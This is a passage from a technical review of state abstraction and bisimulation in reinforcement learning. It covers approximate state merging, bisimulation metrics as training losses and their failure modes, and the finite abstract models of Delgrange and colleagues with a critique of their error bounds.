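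Allowing an error of ε makes the problem hard even with a full table. If s matches t exactly and t matches u exactly, then s matches u, but this can fail with a tolerance because s and u may be almost 2ε apart. Merging states then requires choosing whether to group t with s or with u, and each choice affects the others.

Even-Dar and Mansour prove that finding the smallest such model is NP-hard by turning a known clustering problem into an MDP. Each point becomes a state, each coordinate becomes the reward for one action, and every action leads to a random state. Grouping the states within ε is then the same as grouping the points into tight clusters. They also give a fast approximation algorithm with a weak guarantee. It returns either an exact model up to 2√|S| times as large as the smallest ε-model, or a model no larger than the smallest ε-model but with an error of up to √|S| · ε. With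 810 states, the exact model could be up to 57 times as large as the smallest ε-model, and the smaller model could have an error of up to 28ε.

### Which tasks shrink, and how easily they stop

The experiments by Abel and colleagues include two extremes. In Upworld, an agent on a grid can move left, right or up, and it earns a reward only in the top row. All cells in a row have the same optimal action values, so a grid with 10 rows and 4 columns shrinks from 40 states to 10 with no loss, and it would still shrink to 10 with a million columns. The other task has 100 states and three actions, and each action leads to one of two randomly chosen states. No two states have the same optimal action values, so exact merging removes no states. The first premise therefore holds for tasks with irrelevant variables or repeated situations, and can fail completely for tasks with no regularity.

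Even in a regular task, a tiny change can make the smallest exact model much larger. Suppose that, while picture seven is showing in the grid, a move right fails once in a thousand tries. Bisimulation must then separate picture seven from the other nine in all 72 cells from which a move right is possible, and the smallest exact model grows from 81 states to 153. If someone estimated every probability separately from data, no two estimates would be exactly equal, and all 810 states would remain.

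Some mergers survive such changes much better than others. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) studies Markov chains whose states carry labels instead of rewards, and measures the difference between two states on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, a rigged coin always lands on heads, and a second coin lands on tails with probability ε at each toss. At ε = 0 the two are bisimilar. For any ε above 0 the difference jumps to 1, because the second coin is certain to land on tails eventually and the first never will. In another example, a fair coin and a slightly biased one are each tossed until they land on tails. The difference is then at most 2ε, so a small bias has a small effect.

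Fatmi and colleagues propose a test that runs two copies of the chain side by side, one from each state. The copies' random draws may depend on each other as long as each copy keeps its own probabilities. The merger is robust if the draws can be linked so that the two copies are certain to meet in the same state without ever showing different labels. An algorithm can check this in polynomial time. Under the example policy, the grid's pictures pass the test, since two copies that differ only in their picture can meet after one step. A model that ignores the picture would therefore lose little accuracy if the probabilities were slightly wrong, even though the merger would no longer be exact.

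When a task grows without limit, the exact model often grows with it. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) considers an agent that searches for a goal on an infinite lattice and observes only whether each step took it closer ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). The agent can have infinitely many histories of moves and signals, but eight abstract states, one for each direction of travel, are enough to find the goal in near-optimal time from any distance.

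They tested how much of its history such an agent should keep. A program tabulated the best actions after each possible sequence of recent steps, using starting points within three steps of the goal. It then had to find the goal from 50 steps away. Remembering four steps worked much better than remembering one or two. Performance got worse again with longer memories, because the agent kept meeting sequences missing from the table and had to move at random.

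Their abstractions stay small because they weight errors by how often a given policy visits each state. On an infinite chain with a reward at the left end, two abstract states are enough for a policy that always moves left, one for the end and one for everywhere else. However, the abstract model treats the arrival time as random, while in the real chain the starting position determines it. For a policy that always moves right and never reaches the reward, a single abstract state would be enough. As with the grid's five action groups, the size stays fixed because the model no longer predicts exactly what happens next.

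An abstraction can also be so coarse that it excludes every optimal policy, as keeping only the column does in the grid. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, show that an agent that learns its own abstraction may never notice such a mistake. Their agent scores each candidate abstraction by how well it predicts its own next abstract state. A candidate that merges states with different best actions can score very well without the agent ever collecting data that contradict it. The total reward lost then grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

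The column abstraction would get a perfect score, since the current column and the action always determine the next column. For an episode of H steps, Kandemir and Çelikok bound the loss from merging states, up to a constant factor, by

H · η_R + ½ · H² · η_P,

where η_R is the largest difference in reward between merged states and η_P is the largest total difference in their transition probabilities. For the column abstraction η_P is 0, but η_R is 1 because the goal shares its column with ordinary cells. The bound is therefore H, all the reward that an episode can offer. Tests of an abstract model's predictions about itself cannot reveal this, so a check also has to compare the model with the rewards or with the network's actions.

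## Bisimulation metrics and what training on them achieves

A one-in-a-thousand fault under picture seven nearly doubled the size of the grid's smallest exact model. Two states are either bisimilar or not, so this fault separates two states as completely as the difference between the goal and a corner would. For tasks with continuous measurements, such as joint angles or camera images, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, consider exact merging generally impractical, because infinitesimal changes in the rewards or transitions can undo it. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup had proposed the bisimulation metric as a remedy in 2004. This distance between states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar and grows with the difference in their behaviour.

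### The Wasserstein distance

We can compare two rewards by subtracting one from the other. Comparing two distributions over next states is harder, because ending up in a slightly different state should count for less than ending up in a very different one. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this. If we picture each distribution as a pile of earth spread over the states, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving an amount m over a distance d takes m · d units of work.

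Suppose that states x and y are 4 apart. One distribution puts probability 0.7 on x and 0.3 on y, and the other puts 0.5 on each. The optimal transport plan moves probability 0.2 from x to y, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 · 4 = 0.8. If x and y were only 0.01 apart, the same difference in probabilities would give a distance of 0.002. With more than two states there are many plans, and a computer has to search for the optimal one.

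### A distance defined by itself

The bisimulation metric combines the two comparisons:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(T(· | s, a), T(· | t, a)) ].

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, computed using d as the distance between states. The definition is circular, but it has exactly one solution. We can approximate it by starting with any guess at the distances and repeatedly putting the current guess into the right-hand side to get the next one. If two guesses differ by at most δ on every pair of states, their Wasserstein distances also differ by at most δ, so after discounting, the new guesses differ by at most γδ. Two different solutions therefore can't exist, because an update would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no distance exceeds 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and 66 updates starting from zero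 bring every distance to within 0.01 of its final value.

As a three-state example, consider a gambler who is rich, broke or undecided. A rich gambler earns 1 at every step and stays rich, and a broke one earns 0 and stays broke. An undecided gambler earns 0 and has two actions: betting leads to rich or broke with probability 1/2 each, and quitting leads to broke. In the other two states both actions do nothing. With γ = 0.9:

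- d(rich, broke) = 1 + 0.9 · d(rich, broke), so the distance is 10.
- d(undecided, broke) is the larger of 0.9 · ½ · 10 = 4.5 for betting and 0 for quitting, so it is 4.5.
- d(undecided, rich) is the larger of 1 + 0.9 · ½ · 10 = 5.5 for betting and 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 for quitting, so it is 10.

The distance limits how much the optimal values of two states can differ:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

An undecided gambler's best action is to bet, which is worth 4.5. That value differs from the value of being broke by 4.5, which equals the distance between the two states, and from the value of being rich by 5.5, well below the distance of 10. The metric is pessimistic because it uses the action that makes two states look most different, even if no sensible agent would take it.

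In the grid with the faulty picture, two states that share a cell are now at most 0.009 apart, because the fault moves a probability of 0.001 over a distance of at most 10, and discounting reduces the product by a tenth. The goal is at least 1 away from every other cell. Discounting also prevents the jumps that can occur in Fatmi and colleagues' undiscounted distance, because a difference that takes a thousand steps to appear counts for almost nothing.

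Computing the metric exactly is slow. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (Kemertas and Jepson, 2022) gives a worst-case running time that grows slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of states. For 810 states, the fifth power is about 3.5 × 10¹⁴, so solving the original task directly may well be quicker.

### The distance under one policy

In 2020 Castro removed the maximum over actions by comparing states only under a given policy:

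d_π(s, t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γ · W(P(· | s), P(· | t)).

Here r_π(s) is the expected reward when the policy acts in s, and P gives the transitions of the induced Markov chain. If the gambler always quits, the distance between undecided and broke is 0. If the gambler always bets, undecided is 4.5 from broke and 5.5 from rich. This distance bounds the difference between the policy's values in the two states. It also works with continuous actions, for which the maximum over actions would be intractable.

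*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy-relative metric gives distance 0 to states that differ only in irrelevant noise if the policy ignores that noise. If the policy responds to the noise, the distance can be positive, even when the policy is optimal. This is a drawback for training a robust agent, but it is useful for explaining a network. For example, if the grid network stops whenever picture seven is showing, the metric separates picture seven from the others.

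Like the exact policy-relative relation, though, the metric detects such reactions only if they change the rewards. If the network moved vertically first under picture seven and horizontally first under the other nine, all ten pictures would still be at distance 0 from each other.

### The metric as a training loss

Nobody can tabulate distances between all pairs of images, so Zhang and colleagues trained a network to produce them. Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), uses an encoder φ that turns an observation s into a list of numbers z = φ(s), called its embedding. For a pair of observations i and j from the agent's stored experience, the encoder's loss is

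( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W₂(P̂_i, P̂_j) )²,

where ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. Training thus pushes the distance between two embeddings towards the difference in rewards plus the discounted distance between next embeddings. A second network predicts each next embedding as a bell-shaped distribution P̂. For such distributions, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, W₂, has a simple formula in terms of their means and spreads. The policy takes the embedding as its input, and training updates the policy, encoder and prediction network in turn.

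Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots with videos playing in the background and on a simulated highway with clouds, shadows and changing light. On the highway, the DBC agent drove 179 metres on average. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard learning algorithm that DBC builds on, averaged 123 metres without the metric. They also drew two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, in which neighbouring points showed similar situations against different backgrounds. Such maps can suggest that an encoder ignores the background, but they don't measure how often it fails to do so.

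This loss approximates the metric in the definition in several ways. The rewards are single samples, often collected under older versions of the policy, and a network that is still learning predicts the transitions. DBC also uses one distance measure between current embeddings and another between predicted ones. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, point out that existing proofs of a unique solution don't cover this combination.

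### Collapsing and exploding embeddings

They also identified two ways in which training can fail. In the first, the embedding collapses to a single point. Suppose that an agent in the grid has not yet found the goal, so all its rewards have been 0. An encoder that gives every cell the same embedding then has a loss of zero. The policy receives only the embedding, so it can no longer tell the cells apart, which makes it harder to find the goal and earn the reward that would separate them. The following bound describes the problem:

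largest distance ≤ (largest difference in expected reward under the policy) / (1 − γ).

If the policy earns the same reward everywhere, every distance must be 0. The version with a maximum over all actions doesn't have this problem, since it also includes actions that would lead to the goal.

In the second failure, the embedding grows without bound. If the prediction network places next embeddings 1.2 times as far apart as current ones, then with γ = 0.9 the target for each distance is at least 1.08 times the current distance. Training stretches the embedding to meet the target, which raises the target again, so no finite embedding satisfies the loss. The range of rewards limits distances under the true metric, so Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong shorten any embedding vector longer than half the largest possible distance.

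Two added terms are meant to prevent collapse. The agent receives an intrinsic reward for transitions that its prediction network got wrong, so rewards differ even before the agent finds the goal. An inverse dynamics loss trains the encoder to keep enough information to recover the action from two consecutive embeddings.

In one test, an agent balancing a pole earned a reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC struggled, but limiting the length of the embeddings was enough for it to match SAC. When Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added irrelevant random inputs, SAC failed too, while the length limit combined with intrinsic rewards still solved the task. However, these additions change what the embedding means. A distance that includes intrinsic rewards is no longer the bisimulation metric of the original task, at least until those rewards fade, and inverse dynamics can separate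 states that the metric would merge.

### How much the metric contributes

Higher rewards alone can't show that an encoder learned a good metric, since these methods add several other components to SAC. Luo and colleagues set out to separate the effects. They compared five metric-learning methods:

- DBC;
- DBC-normed, which adds the limit on embedding length;
- MICo, which replaces the Wasserstein distance with the average distance between independently drawn next states;
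- SimSR, which also draws next states independently but compares embeddings only by direction;
- RAP, which corrects the reward difference for randomness in the policy's actions.

The baselines were SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP trains its encoder so that the current embedding and action predict the reward and the next embedding, and it uses no metric loss. Learning to predict the next embedding is called self-prediction.

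The tasks were simulated control problems, such as making a jointed robot run. The agent received measurements such as joint angles in 20 tasks and images in 14. Luo and colleagues added irrelevant random numbers to the measurements, in some tests mixing them with the real ones, and put photographs, videos or random pixels behind the robots. This irrelevant background filled between 93% and almost 100% of each image. They tested 370 combinations of task and noise, with 12 training runs for each combination that used measurements and five for each that used images.

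They also measured directly how well each encoder ignored noise. For an observation, a positive example has the same task-relevant state but different noise, and a negative example is another observation drawn at random. If Pos and Neg are the average embedding distances to the two kinds of example, the denoising factor is

(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

An encoder that ignores the noise completely scores 1, and one that puts positive and negative examples equally far away on average scores 0. If the average distance is 1 for positive examples and 3 for negative ones, the score is 0.5. An encoder can score 1 without keeping everything it needs. In the grid, for example, an encoder that keeps only the column would score 1 as long as the agent visits more than one column. The score is an average over the situations the agent visits, so a rare reaction to noise would hardly affect it.

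SimSR earned the highest rewards on most measurement tasks and RAP on most image tasks. SAC and DeepMDP were strong competitors, and DBC was consistently the worst. RAP's success is weak evidence for the metric, because its published settings, which Luo and colleagues kept, give one part of its distance a weight of one millionth. They remark that this "almost disables metric learning". The grey videos that earlier papers commonly used as distractions were also little harder than a plain background.

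SimSR's advantage came largely from self-prediction and from normalization, which rescales embeddings to a standard size. The table shows average rewards out of 1,000 on six measurement tasks with strong noise. "Normalized" means that Luo and colleagues added a standard form of normalization to the encoder's output. SimSR already includes its own form of normalization.

| Task | DBC | DBC, normalized | DeepMDP | DeepMDP, normalized | SimSR |
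|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, balance | 814 | 944 | 929 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Finger, turn (easy) | 202 | 194 | 327 | 955 | 927 |
| Walker, run | 24 | 343 | 348 | 776 | 761 |
| Quadruped, run | 220 | 291 | 381 | 891 | 847 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 98 | 96 | 168 | 926 | 885 |
| Hopper, hop | 0.3 | 6 | 31 | 195 | 234 |

With normalization DeepMDP performs about as well as SimSR, although it uses no metric at all.

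In the most direct test of the metric, a SAC agent collected experience on the same six tasks, and a separate encoder learned from it without influencing the agent. Encoders trained only on a metric loss filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only on self-prediction. Normalization helped the self-prediction encoders substantially and the metric encoders only modestly. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't improve the results further. Luo and colleagues conclude that the metric loss by itself has a marginal benefit. Their experiments cover continuous control with SAC, so the metric might matter more in other settings.

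In these experiments, learning to predict the reward and next abstract state worked better than learning distances between abstract states. This doesn't count against bisimulation itself, because exact bisimulation requires an abstract state to determine the reward and the distribution over next abstract states, and DeepMDP trains for both directly.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Later papers have tried to improve the metric. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that the policy-relative metric compares rewards only by their averages. In their example, a policy chooses at random between two actions in each of two states. One action is worth 1 and the other 0, but a different action is worth 1 in each state. The average rewards match, so the metric gives the states a distance of 0 although the policy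 acts differently in them. Their revision draws an action in each state independently and averages the size of the difference between the two rewards, which makes the distance positive. The same calculation also gives each state a positive distance from itself, so identical behaviour no longer guarantees a distance of 0. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also let training adjust the balance between present rewards and future differences. They tested the revision by the rewards that agents trained with it earned on nine simulated control tasks and three robot-arm tasks, and report a significant improvement.

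To prevent collapse, *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) replaces the real rewards in the metric with random draws from a reward predictor. The predictor's spread σ can't fall below a fixed minimum, so distances stay positive even where every real reward is 0. Predicted rewards led to better performance than real ones on most of the three tasks compared. The full method, which also uses the metric to reward exploration, succeeded 87.9% of the time on a difficult task in which a robot arm pulls an object with a stick. However, the random draws also separate bisimilar states. Two states with identical predictions still have an average reward gap of about 1.13σ, so part of the distance is noise added to prevent collapse.

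Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, leave the target metric alone and change how the network measures distance between embeddings. Their formula,

√( (z − z′)ᵀ G (z − z′) ),

weights the differences between two embeddings with a matrix G that a small network computes for each pair. When they added it to a version of DBC, the average reward rose from 350 to 524 on a running task and from 33 to 181 on a hopping task.

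They also tested letting a network learn any function from two embeddings to a distance. With the encoder frozen, this network quickly reduced the metric loss, so the loss could fall without the embedding improving. Agents trained with this unrestricted distance earned substantially lower rewards. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps have the same problem. With Roh and colleagues' restricted formula, the loss fell much less while the encoder was frozen, but it reached a similar level once the encoder could learn too.

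### From an embedding to a finite model

An embedding in which similar states lie close together has no list of abstract states and no table of transitions, so a model checker can't use it directly. Clustering could supply both. Choose a radius ε, divide the states into groups in which no two are more than 2ε apart, and average the rewards and transitions within each group. If the distances are exact, the policy's value in the resulting model differs from its true value by at most

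2ε / (1 − γ).

With a learned embedding, other errors come in. For rewards between 0 and 1, the result of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong gives the bound

( 2ε + E_d + 2E_r/(1 − γ) + 2γE_T/(1 − γ) ) / (1 − γ),

where E_d is the largest error in the embedding distances, E_r the largest error in the rewards and E_T the largest error in the predicted transitions. With γ = 0.9, E_T must be below about 0.0056 for the bound to be less than 1, even if everything else is perfect. With γ = 0.99 it must be below about 0.00005. All of these are worst cases over every state, so testing a sample of images can't establish them.

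An abstraction with a bounded value error can also omit information a verifier needs. On the 101 by 101 grid with the example policy and γ = 0.9, the 101 classes of policy-relative bisimulation fit into 15 groups if states in a group may be up to 0.5 apart. One group contains every cell 29 or more moves from the goal. If a faulty network stood still forever in a distant corner, that corner would fit into the same group, because a stream of rewards that starts 29 steps from now is worth less than 0.5. The 15-state model therefore can't show whether the agent always reaches the goal. A discount factor of 0.99 would separate the corner on this grid, but it would make the error bound ten times larger for the same ε.

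The number of groups a trained embedding would need depends on how its states are spread out. Most of the encoders in Luo and colleagues' study output 50 numbers, and splitting the range of each number in half gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, boxes. Most would presumably be empty, but someone would have to prove that no input lands in them. Kemertas and Jepson show that some faster approximations of the metric overestimate distances, which can increase the number of groups needed for the same ε.

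Kemertas and Jepson come closest to studying the finite model itself. Their algorithm clusters the states, evaluates the policy on the clusters, improves it and repeats. In experiments on finite tasks, where a program can list every state, they examine how performance trades off against the capacity of the representation and computing time. The evidence for encoders that read images consists mainly of rewards, success rates and denoising scores, which don't show how many abstract states an explanation would need or whether a program could check them.

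Checking would also have to include the encoder, because even after clustering, the state map consists of the whole image network and a rule that assigns its output to a group. Some methods train the encoder to output one of a finite set of codes, so they need no separate clustering step.

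## Finite models learned from a policy, with error bounds

An encoder that outputs nine bits can produce at most 512 codes. If a second network gives the probabilities of moving from one code to another, the codes become the states of a finite abstract model, and a model checker can search all of it. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learned such models from already trained policies. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, learned them with a faster method. Both papers bound the difference between the model's behaviour and the agent's, using two errors that can be estimated by running the agent.

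### Reward and transition losses

The two errors come from DeepMDP, one of the baselines in Luo and colleagues' comparison. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, point out that an Atari game shows 33,600 pixels, although the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play Pong. They train an encoder φ together with an abstract reward function R̄ and an abstract transition function T̄. For a state s and an action a, the training losses are

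reward loss = | R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a) |,

transition loss = W( φT(· | s, a), T̄(· | φ(s), a) ).

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, and φT(· | s, a) is the distribution we get by drawing the next state from the real environment and encoding it. If both losses are zero for every state and action, the encoder merges only bisimilar states.

Gelada and colleagues first bound the error in the model's action values by the largest losses over all states and actions. Nobody can measure these maximums in a large task, so they also prove similar bounds for local losses, which are averages over the states and actions that a policy visits. Ordinary network training can minimise these averages, and they can be estimated from data collected by running the policy. The resulting bounds hold only on average. DeepMDP's embeddings are lists of real numbers, so its abstract model is still infinite.

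### From a trained policy to a finite model

Delgrange and colleagues run the trained policy in the environment, store the steps, and use them to train several networks together. In one of their tasks, CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Each state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed.

The encoder computes several numbers from the state and converts each to a bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. This hard threshold has no useful gradient, so a smooth S-shaped curve replaces it during training. Known formulas, rather than the network, set some of the bits. In CartPole, they set three of the nine, which record whether the cart is too far to the side, whether the pole leans too far, and whether the episode has just ended. Safe and unsafe states therefore never share a code. The other six bits leave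 64 codes for all the safe states of an episode.

The abstract transition function predicts the next code one bit at a time, using the bits it has already predicted. The 2023 paper shows why this matters with an example in which one bit means "goal", another means "unsafe", and the agent's next state is the goal with probability 1/2 and unsafe with probability 1/2. A model that predicts each bit independently gets both probabilities right but also gives probability 1/4 to being at the goal and unsafe at once, which never happens.

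Another network, the distilled policy π̄, chooses an action from the code alone. If the task has continuous actions, π̄ picks one of a few abstract actions, and a separate network converts it into an exact action, such as a specific engine thrust. The training loss makes π̄ imitate the original policy by comparing two long-run distributions of codes and actions, one from running the original policy in the environment and the other from running π̄ in the abstract model. The loss also includes the reward and transition losses and the error in reconstructing each state from its code.

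The 2021 version trained a similar set of networks to make the recorded runs as probable as possible. Its encoder sent all states to one or two codes, much like the collapsing embeddings of DBC, unless Delgrange and colleagues added a schedule of extra loss terms and a store of experience that favoured rarely used codes. Training also reduced the transition loss only indirectly. They saw no collapse with the 2023 version, which distilled policies up to ten times faster.

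### The two bounds

Suppose the agent runs π̄ in the real environment, encoding each state before it acts. Let ξ(s) be the long-run share of time it spends in state s, and let L_R and L_T be the average reward and transition losses over its visits. In a finite model, the Wasserstein distance in the transition loss becomes the total variation distance, which lies between 0 and 1. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of codes.

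Let d be the bisimulation distance relative to π̄, extended so that it can compare a real state with a code. The distance d(s, φ(s)) is small if π̄ has nearly the same future in the environment from s as in the abstract model from φ(s). The average bound is

average of d(s, φ(s)) over visits ≤ (L_R + γL_T) / (1 − γ).

The pair bound applies to any two states s and t with the same code:

d(s, t) ≤ (L_R + γL_T) / (1 − γ) · ( 1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t) ).

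The average bound comes from following the average distance, D, over one step. Errors in the reward add at most L_R, and errors in the next code add at most γL_T. The rest of D is the average distance at the next step, discounted by γ. Since ξ describes the agent's long-run visits, that next-step average is also D. Therefore D ≤ L_R + γL_T + γD, which rearranges to the bound. The argument needs long-run averages that don't depend on where the agent started, so Delgrange and colleagues join separate episodes into one endless run by adding a reset state between them.

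A single state's distance to its code, multiplied by its share of visits ξ(s), can't exceed D, the average distance over all visits, so d(s, φ(s)) is at most D/ξ(s). Two states with the same code are no further apart than the sum of their distances to that code, which gives the pair bound.

We can estimate the losses with only a simulator. For L_T, we run π̄ and average 1 − T̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a) over the observed steps, so a step adds little to the estimate if the model gave a high probability to the code that came next. After ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps, neither estimate is more than ε too low, with probability at least 1 − δ. The 2021 experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires about 33,000 steps.

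### Results on five control tasks

Delgrange and colleagues tested the 2023 method on CartPole and four other standard tasks: rocking a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar), swinging up a two-jointed arm (Acrobot), swinging a rod upright and holding it there (Pendulum), and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). For each task, they trained five models from different random starting points and averaged the distilled policies' returns over 30 episodes. In their plots, the returns reach those of the original policies and sometimes exceed them.

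For each task, they then picked the distilled policy with the best compromise between return and losses and computed the probability that it fails in its abstract model. In CartPole, failing means reaching an unsafe position or angle. In the other tasks, it means ending the episode without reaching the goal, without a safe landing, or outside the safe region. The table shows their results for γ = 0.99 and the average bound that follows from the two losses.

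| Task | Abstract states | L_R | L_T | Average bound | Value gap | Failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 40 | 3.71 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 39 | 2.84 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 68 | 2.22 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 56 | 4.33 | 0.035 |

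The value gap is the difference between the average discounted return that π̄ earned in the environment and the discounted return computed in the abstract model, both from the start of an episode.

The failure probabilities are discounted too, so a failure at step t counts as 0.99ᵗ of a failure. If every Pendulum episode lasted 200 steps and failures happened only at the end, each failure would count as 0.13, and the 0.035 in the table would mean that about 26% of episodes fail.

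### Testing the average bound

For CartPole the average bound is (0.005 + 0.99 · 0.400) / 0.01, or about 40, which rules nothing out because the distance can't exceed 1. The bisimulation metric as defined earlier could reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, but Delgrange and colleagues' 2021 paper multiplies the reward difference in the policy-relative metric by 1 − γ. Rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so two rewards differ by at most 1, and no distance can exceed (1 − γ) + γ = 1. A second version of the distance, which compares labels such as "unsafe" instead of rewards, also has a maximum of 1. The bounds for the other four tasks are just as uninformative, since even LunarLander's is 15 times the maximum.

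A tighter version in the 2021 paper hardly helps. It does not divide L_R, and it multiplies L_T by γK_R/(1 − γK_T), where K_R is the largest difference in expected reward between two abstract states, and K_T is the largest total variation distance between their distributions over the next abstract state. If even one pair of abstract states has no successor in common, K_T is 1. The CartPole bound then falls below 1 only if K_R is below about 0.025, so all abstract states must earn almost the same reward.

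The 2021 experiments mostly gave transition losses (L_T) between 1/5 and 3/5, and Delgrange and colleagues write that these losses bound both the distance and the difference in value. But their formulas multiply L_T by a factor, so this is true only if the factor is small enough. For the label-based distance, the factor is γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 1/2.

The failure probabilities have a similar bound. Averaged over visits, the discounted failure probability in the model differs from the real one by at most γL_T/(1 − γ). For MountainCar this is about 38, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The 0 in the table is correct for the model with 1,024 states, but the theorem doesn't limit how often the real agent fails.

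With the same reward loss, the CartPole bound would fall below 1 only if L_T dropped from 0.40 to about 0.005. Estimating L_T precisely enough would also take many samples, because at γ = 0.99 an uncertainty of 0.01 in L_T adds 0.99 to the bound. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.001 takes about 3.3 million steps. With the current losses, the bound is informative only for γ below 0.71, where a reward ten steps away counts for at most about 3% as much as an immediate one.

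Delgrange and colleagues reply that the true L_T is often lower than the estimate. This can happen when the environment is random. For example, a perfect model of the grid that kept the picture would have a true L_T of 0 but an estimated L_T of 0.9, because it can give the next picture a probability of only 1/10. But the two are equal in a deterministic environment, and CartPole's simulated physics are deterministic between restarts, so its estimated L_T of 0.40 must be mostly real error.

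Some of that error is unavoidable when a model merges states. Suppose an agent moves right along a corridor, and the encoder groups the cells in threes. The agent's exact cell determines whether it leaves its group on the next step, but the model can only predict that it leaves with probability 1/3. The prediction is off by 1/3 in two of the three cells and by 2/3 in the other, so L_T is 4/9, or about 0.44. The model still gets the agent's average speed exactly right because these errors cancel, whereas the bound allows for errors that are all in the same direction.

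The value gaps suggest that errors also cancelled in the experiments. If the reported values use the reward scale that the theory assumes, gaps could be as large as 100, but the largest in the table is 4.33. This is good evidence that the abstract models predict returns well from the start of an episode, though it comes from sampled runs and from comparing a single number per task.

### The distilled policy and the original network

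Even a bound far below 1 would apply only to the distilled policy π̄, not to the original network. The grid network from earlier stands still at (1, 1) whenever picture seven is showing. If the encoder drops the picture, π̄ can't react to it. A model checker would correctly find that π̄ reaches the goal from (1, 1) in eight steps, but the original network sometimes takes nine.

Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this limit and see an advantage in it. The original policy may treat bisimilar states differently for no good reason, and distillation can remove those differences. They also take a failed distillation as a sign that the original policy wasn't robust, and they found it laborious to distil policies that are highly sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots. Removing the differences helps an owner who is willing to run π̄ in place of the original, but not someone who has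 to explain the original network.

An agent that runs π̄ still needs the encoder. The MountainCar networks have two layers of 512 neurons each, so the encoder uses about 267,000 weights to map each position and speed to one of 1,024 codes. The model checker examines the transitions between codes, but not how the encoder assigns codes to positions and speeds.

### Rare states

Even if better training reduced the average bound to 0.01, a state that the agent visits once in 100,000 steps could still be at the maximum distance of 1 from its code, since it would add only 0.00001 to the average. Delgrange and colleagues chose to average over the agent's own visits so that the bound covers the states that π̄ is likely to meet. This is reasonable for predicting ordinary performance, but rare states matter most in an explanation of all inputs, because training and testing have covered them least.

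The pair bound applies to individual states, but it weakens as they become rarer. If s and t each account for one step in a thousand, the pair bound is 2,000 times the average bound, so 0.01 becomes 20. The pair bound is infinite for a state that π̄ never visits. In the five control tasks, the states are lists of real numbers, and the agent almost never returns to exactly the same one. Practically every ξ(s) is therefore zero, and the pair bound gives no information. The bound shows that small local losses make states with the same code close to one another only if those states have a large enough share of visits, although the 2023 paper concludes this for all states with the same code.

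### Composing models and keeping them valid

Later work avoids the gap between the original and the distilled policy by training the policy on the codes from the start. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) alternate between improving a policy and improving the abstraction it uses. The agent then runs the same policy that appears in the abstract model.

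Several such policies can be combined to solve longer tasks. The environment consists of rooms joined by a known map, and a separate policy learns to reach each exit of each room without touching an obstacle. The abstract models estimate how likely each policy is to succeed. A program uses these estimates and the map to build a small decision process and compute which exit the agent should take in each room. A policy's chance of success depends on where the agent enters the room, which in turn depends on the plan. To make each room's guarantee reusable, the method estimates the entry points under a planner that chooses exits at random.

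In the case study, an agent has to cross a large grid with moving obstacles. A standard learning algorithm, DQN, never found a policy that reached the target, even with extra rewards to guide it. The combined controller succeeded with high probability, close to what the abstract models predicted. The guarantee for the whole controller still depends on the average error of each abstraction, so an error in a rarely visited part of a room can go unnoticed.

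Losses estimated from old visits may also become invalid when the agent or its surroundings change. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, writes that current estimates of abstraction error are "conservative and often static". In one example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates while the agent learns, and treating the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data about it.

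The paper is a research agenda without experiments, but it points to Deep SPI, also from 2026, as one step in this direction. Deep SPI adapts to deep networks an older technique that changes a policy only if the change improves it under every model consistent with the data. According to Delgrange, such work does not yet provide practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions.

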